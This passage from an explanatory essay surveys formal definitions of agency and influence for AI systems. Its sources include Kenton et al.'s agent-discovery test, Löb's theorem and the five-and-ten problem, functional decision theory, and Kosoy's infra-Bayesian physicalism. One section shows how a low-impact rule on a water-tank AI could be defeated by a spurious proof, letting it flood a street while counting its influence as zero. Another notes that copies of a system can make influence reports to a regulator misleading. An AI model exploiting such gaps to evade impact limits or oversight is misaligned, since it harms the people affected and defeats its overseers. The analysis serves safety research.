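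Garrabrant and colleagues also use frames to describe agents inside other agents, such as the sales department inside a corporation. This approach suits an AI system that runs on many machines, since the analyst can treat each machine or the whole system as an agent. The framework helps the analyst compare these descriptions but doesn't determine which one to use.

Swapping the rows and columns gives another valid frame, in which the weather is the agent and the person with the umbrella is the environment. The definition of plasticity relies on a similar symmetry. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to models that give agent and environment the same form, because they don't explain what is special about an agent. It places the important boundary inside the system, between a coarse level with its own law and a detailed level at which the body and the environment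 form one dynamical system. The objection is weaker against a measure of influence, since even weather can have influence, but anyone using a symmetric model must still say which side to measure.

### Testing whether a system would change its policy

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experimental test. On their definition, an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if its customers reacted to prices differently. A rock blocking a pipe affects the flow of water, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

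The test needs a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, to determine how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. An ordinary intervention changes one outcome after the system has settled on a policy, whereas an intervention on a mechanism variable changes how a variable depends on its causes, and the system can learn about that change, for instance through many trials.

In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these two results swap, and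 a mouse that learns of the change will go left. The mouse will also switch sides if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the side it did not choose.

The algorithm turns such experiments into a diagram of agents and goals.

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed and vary the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
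2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, cut the effects of W on other ordinary variables. If V's mechanism still responds to W's, mark the arrow as terminal.
3. Cut the effects of V on other ordinary variables instead. If V's mechanism still responds, remove the mark, because V isn't adapting for the sake of its effects.
4. Where a terminal arrow remains, V is a decision and W is a utility. Variables that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

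The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its policy stops responding to the ice. So the mouse's position is only a means to getting the cheese, getting the cheese is the utility, and the choice of direction is the decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every intervention and always break ties the same way, and the experimenters must be able to impose any rule on any variable. These conditions can hold in a small simulation but not in a government or a company.

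If someone converts a heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent under this definition. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently. A policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, since it may change its behaviour after reading that the valve's controls work in reverse, much as a person would. Whether it is an agent then depends on whether the message counts as part of the intervention.

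The test also exposes a gap in the argument that the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, has no incentive to influence opinions. Suppose the developers trained the click-prediction model on data about users who had seen recommended posts. If people reacted differently to posts, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. They conclude that the incentive diagrams are reliable only when the mechanisms of non-decision variables don't depend on other mechanisms.

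Even the number of agents the algorithm finds can depend on the model's level of detail. The system discussed earlier estimates the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the model represents the estimating part and the picking part separately, the algorithm finds two agents with different goals. In a coarser model, it finds one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that the verdict also depends on how one writes the model. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model includes mechanism variables, although the causal structure is essentially the same without them. The paper proposes a continuous measure, based on predictive error, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Neither approach measures influence, since a mouse can pursue cheese with perfect consistency and affect almost nothing else.

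Conversely, something can have influence without being an agent in this sense. No cell in the grid would change its rule if its effects on other cells changed, so the test finds no agents. But the middle column still sends 3 bits to its environment at every step.

### Whether agency depends on the frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first making choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They divide agency into four parts and argue that each depends on such a choice.

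An agent needs a boundary, but when a person explores a room with a stick, the boundary could plausibly include or exclude the stick. An agent must be the source of its actions, but which variables count as decisions depends on which ones the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. An agent has a goal, but any behaviour is optimal for a reward that is always zero, and even a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Finally, an agent adapts. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive if every change of output counts as adaptation, but the policy is also a single function that never changes.

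Abel and colleagues describe the argument as philosophical. They don't define a frame of reference mathematically or prove the claim, though they expect both to be possible.

Experiments can rule out some of the goals we might assign to an agent. If the reward is always zero, all policies are equally good whatever the experimenters change. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always break ties in the same way, so an agent with this reward would never switch policies. A mouse that switches when the cheese moves therefore can't be maximising it. But the assumption about ties is a choice, so some freedom to assign goals remains.

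A broader reply is that an answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, as long as the frame is stated. Anyone can then check that the row sends 0 bits and the column sends 3. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) takes this approach, starting with two interacting subsystems specified by an observer and treating the boundary, scale of observation and time horizon as parts of the experiment's specification. Abel and colleagues also suggest comparing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should call something an agent when doing so is useful.

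Much of the argument doesn't affect influence. Removal and causal strength apply to a rock as well as to a person, so they don't require deciding whether the system has goals or adapts. They do require a boundary and a list of variables, and people may benefit from where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an AI system, any of which could do the work of the rest. As in BACKUP, removing one copy changes almost nothing, and the company could truthfully report that result to a regulator who needed to know the effect of removing all of them. Drawing one boundary around all the copies avoids this, but if they run the same program and always choose alike, it is unclear what it means for one of them to choose differently.

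## Influence when the agent's choice is determined or predicted in advance

A program computes a mathematical function, so a thousand copies given the same input produce the same output. For the same reason, a single program could not have produced a different output on that input. The AI system at the water tank opens the valve whenever the level is 3. A history in which it left the valve shut at level 3 is therefore impossible, as long as the program and the hardware stay the same. Yet comparing the actual world with an alternative seems to require such histories.

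A second problem arises in PREDICTOR, where a rival copies the trading program and sells first. The program's policy therefore determines Y, but its last-minute action doesn't affect Y.

An analyst outside the model can largely ignore the first problem, because the operation do(A = 0) replaces the equation for A whether or not the old equation ever gave 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that anyone who can swap one agent for another has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Many designs for low-impact AI require the system to calculate its own influence, and such a system starts without that separation.

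### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its world. If the agent is certain it will take one bill, it can't use conditional probabilities to evaluate taking the other, because that would mean dividing by zero.

The agent in the survey instead searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x, taking the $10 yields y, and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The search succeeds, though one would expect it to fail. To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

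1. Suppose P has a proof and the agent finds it.
2. The agent then takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of P is true, because the agent gets $5.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this by going through steps 1 to 4.
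6. According to Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So P has a proof, and with enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5.

P is true as a statement of logic but wrong as a description of what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, and because the agent never takes the $10, it never sees evidence of the mistake.

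The same argument can defeat a limit on influence. Suppose the AI system at the tank would gain something by opening a valve that floods the street. Its designers let it open the valve only if it can prove that the street will flood whether or not it does so. In fact, the street floods only if the valve opens. If the proof existed, the system would open the valve and the street would flood. The statement "if the valve stays shut, the street floods" would then also be true, because the valve would not stay shut. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the system floods the street and calculates its influence on the flood as zero.

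*Embedded Agency* considers several repairs. An agent that looks for short proofs first takes the $10 in this simple world, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But if the world's code is more complicated, the misleading proof can be the shorter one. Making the agent uncertain about its hardware prevents division by zero, but its predictions can still be absurd. For example, an agent that turns right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits will associate turning right with everything else a damaged agent might do.

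A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally take a random action that it can't predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each action leads to. But an action taken unpredictably may have different effects from the same action taken as a policy. Suppose an employer can read the source code of applicants for a security guard job. The employer might hire an applicant with a tiny chance of stealing at random, but not one whose policy is to steal.

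Randomised trials have the same limitation. Testers who override an AI system's outputs at random learn the effects of outputs that nobody expected, but not how people would respond if they knew that the system regularly gave those outputs.

### Changing only the physical action

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by changing it and its causal effects while holding the rest of the world fixed. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write its rule as choosing the action a that maximises E[V | do(A = a)], where V is the value of the outcome. Average causal effect and information flow are also calculated by intervening on the action, so both assign zero influence to the last-minute action in PREDICTOR.

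This zero is defensible because an analyst who wants to measure the program's influence can instead edit its code before the rival copies it. The edit is an ordinary cause of what both programs do. This method probably covers most real cases involving AI systems, since a rival or regulator usually predicts a system by running a copy or studying its past behaviour.

This account doesn't cover a predictor who has had no contact with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although changing one would not affect the other.

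Intervening on the action can also make influence look larger than it is. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death perfectly predicts where a person will be tomorrow and goes there. The person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Suppose the person will stay, so Death's appointment book already lists Damascus. Setting the action to "flee" doesn't change the book, so the person survives. By this method, the choice has complete influence over survival, although the person dies whichever city they choose.

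### Changing the output of the computation

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which intervenes on the output of the mathematical function that the agent computes. Two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, so a change in its output changes both. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a scribe writes down a calculator's answer, the note also depends on the function the calculator computes. Two calculators that both happen to be pink don't have their color in common through such a dependence, because painting one green wouldn't change the other.

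*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a graph to describe the difference. The function's output is a separate variable with arrows to both the action and the prediction, so intervening on the output changes both.

Let F be the output of the trading program's function, and suppose the rival predicts it correctly 99 per cent of the time. Then A = F, and Y equals F with probability 0.99. The two interventions give

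P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0,
P(Y = 1 | do(F = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(F = 0)) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

If both outputs are equally common, the information flow from F to Y is 0.92 bits. With a perfect prediction it is 1 bit, as in COPY.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. If only the action is changed, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. If the function's output is changed, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

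This method doesn't treat every strong correlation as influence. In another standard problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Of people with the lesion, 99 per cent get cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. The lesion doesn't compute or predict anyone's decision, so changing the output of a smoker's decision function leaves the risk of cancer the same.

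The table shows how much each intervention changes the probability of the outcome.

| Case | Changing the action | Changing the function's output |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 |
| PREDICTOR, perfect prediction | 0 | 1 |
| PREDICTOR, 99 per cent accurate | 0 | 0.98 |
| Death in Damascus, survival of a person who stays | 1 | 0 |
| Smoking lesion, cancer | 0 | 0 |

Changing the output also reveals influence from responses that an agent never has to make. Suppose a blackmailer has information whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000, and could demand $1,000 to keep it private. She sends the demand only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she mistakes an agent that would refuse for one that would pay 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The policy of refusing reduces the probability of blackmail from 1 to 0.0009.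 In nearly every case no demand arrives, and a record of the agent's actions would not show why. Credible threats get some of their influence in this way.

### What else changes when the output changes

A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so "if the output had been different" resembles "if 6288 + 1048 had not been 7336". Philosophers call such statements counterpossibles, and researchers in this field often call them logical counterfactuals. There is no agreed definition of them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume they are given a graph showing how each variable depends on the function's output. They think learning how to discover such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

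The tank's rule shows the difficulty. At level 3, the program checks whether 3 is less than or equal to 3. Since it is, the program opens the valve. The valve would stay shut only if the comparison failed or the program contained a different instruction. If the comparison failed, every cash machine and aircraft that relied on it might also behave differently. With a different instruction, the program would compute a different function.

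The same problem arises when we ask what would happen if the agent used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the predictor would still be modelling the old function, so we would have to imagine that every model of the old function behaves like the new one. That requires knowing how things would change if a function gave an output that it doesn't give.

They reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about the consequences of conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people think about how others predict them. An agent also needs to answer only a narrow question about its own predictors. The comparison with conjectures helps less when everyone knows the answer, as with the tank's rule, where everyone knows that 3 is less than or equal to 3.

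Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theory involves imagining impossible worlds, as their own theory does, because a deterministic agent can take only one action. This is a fair reply to the charge that only their theory has this problem. Their theory is still harder to apply, because researchers have established methods for finding causal graphs but no comparable ones for mathematical dependence.

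A second objection is that this way of counting influence may be too broad. If engineers in another town independently write the same rule for their own tank, changing the function's output changes the valves in both towns. The function therefore has influence in both, although neither machine affects the other and few people would say that the first town's AI system controls the second town's water. This way of counting is more useful for a company that runs a thousand copies of one program, because it measures the effect of all the copies together. But if an analyst credits each copy with that total and adds up the results, the company appears to have a thousand times its real influence.

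Influence over programs that are similar but not identical is even harder to define. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent might have full "logical control" over exact copies and sharply less over less similar agents, but it leaves open how to calculate the decrease. Measuring how often two programs agree isn't enough. Two trading programs might agree on 99 days out of 100 because they share most of their code, or because the right trade is usually obvious. Only the shared code gives much reason to think that if one program's output were different, the other's would be too.

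### Asking which programs the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a third approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. Kosoy explains it in episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about AI safety research. The theory starts with a joint hypothesis about mathematics and physics, rather than with a marked agent, and uses it to work out which programs the physical universe is running.

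The hypothesis concerns pairs (y, x), where x is a state of the physical world and y lists an output for every program under consideration. Only one list is correct, but a reasoner with limited computing power doesn't know which. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This lets the reasoner leave some probabilities unspecified, and it judges each policy by the worst case in the set.

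An operation called the bridge transform adds a third item, α, which is a set of lists that includes y. The physical facts don't distinguish between the lists in α, so α represents what those facts reveal about the outputs of programs. The transform enforces this by testing each distribution over the triples (y, α, x). The test uses a rule to replace each list y with a list, and discards the cases where the new list falls outside α. For every possible rule, what remains of the distribution over the new list and x must be compatible with the original hypothesis.

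If two lists in α differ only in one program's output, the physical facts can't depend on that output. If a different output would have changed the facts, α can't contain both lists, and the program counts as running.

With a single program whose output is 0 or 1, and no information about which, the result is simple. Each output leads to a probability distribution over physical states. The highest probability that the program is not running is

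1 − d(physics if the output is 0, physics if the output is 1),

where d is the total variation distance, the same distance that served to compare the world with and without the agent. Suppose a lamp lights nine times in ten if the output is 1 and one time in ten if it is 0. The distance is 0.8, so the program is running with a probability of at least 0.8.

When the program in MASKED outputs A, the distance is 0 if the physical state includes only the light, and the program might not be running at all. Adding the hidden coin to the state raises the distance to 1, and the program is then certainly running. In PREDICTOR with a perfect copy, Y alone reveals the output, so the program is running even if nobody switches on the original, because the rival runs it.

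This works in a deterministic world because the alternatives are mathematical answers that the reasoner hasn't ruled out. But the result depends on what the reasoner doesn't know. If the reasoner had definite probabilities for every output, the transform would imply that nearly all programs are always running, just as the universe is always "running" 2 + 2. The tank's rule is so simple that the theory can treat it as a program that may or may not be running only if the reasoner pretends not to know what it does.

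The test is also one-sided, because it can show that a program is running but never that one is not. A closer look at the physical world might reveal details that depend on further programs. The test also reveals little about the size of an effect, since a program that changes one spare memory cell and a program that runs a government can both have a distance of 1.

Kosoy and Appel limit the influence they attribute to an agent's choice. To evaluate a policy, they fix the agent's output only for histories in which the universe has actually run all the agent's earlier decisions. Under this definition, which they describe as tentative, an agent is not responsible for copies that someone has started with false memories.

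### Precursors

Kosoy uses the theory in a proposal for AI systems that find out whom they should help. The system looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from running. In terms of the bridge transform, an agent is a precursor if its program is running and the AI's program would not have run had the agent's program followed some other policy. This defines potential influence over a single event, the AI's existence.

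The precursors include the person who pressed the start button, that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. The definition considers every policy, however unlikely, so it includes almost anyone with access to the machine or its history. It handles backups better than a test that only removes the agent. If two engineers were each ready to press the button, removing one would have changed nothing, but both are precursors because either could have smashed the computer.

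The proposal therefore needs further filters. One keeps only agents whose actions the AI could affect very quickly, for example because they are in the same room. Another uses a rough model of human thinking to exclude cats and aliens. Finding the right person depends largely on these filters, which are not part of the definition of influence.

The system would then infer the precursor's goals and help to achieve them. The theory requires that an agent never prefer the universe to run fewer programs, which makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome. Many people can imagine something worse, and Kosoy has found no solution to this problem that avoids a strange philosophical conclusion.

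### Alternatives at the level of agents

A different reply to determinism is that an agent's options exist at the level of description that includes the agent. List (2025) applies this view to AI in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He counts a system as having free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternative possibilities, and controls its actions. When people explain why a self-driving car went through a junction instead of stopping, they presuppose that stopping was an option. List argues that if such explanations are the best available, they are evidence that the options are real, even if a deterministic algorithm drives the car.

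In the water tank example, the exact level determines the valve's position, but a less detailed description can leave both positions possible. In the long run, the level is 3 in a quarter of the hours, 4 in half of them and 5 in the rest. Suppose an official records only whether the level is "low" (4 or less) or "high" (above 4). When the level is low, the valve opens in a third of the hours and stays shut in the others.

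The missing detail can still distort a measure of influence. In the official's records, a low level becomes high within an hour half the time if the valve is open, and never if it is shut. But if someone opened the valve in randomly chosen hours when the level was low, the level would become high five times out of six. The records understate the effect because the system opens the valve only when the exact level is 3. So even with alternatives at the coarser level, measuring influence still requires interventions.

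Under List's condition of control, a system's goal controls an action if the system wouldn't have acted without the goal, and would have acted in the same way with that goal in similar circumstances. This could help an analyst decide whether to attribute an action to the system's goals or to a hardware fault. Measuring influence also requires following the action's effects on the rest of the world.

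In PREDICTOR, for example, selling and holding may both be real options for the trading program in List's sense, but its choice between them at the last minute has no influence on Y.
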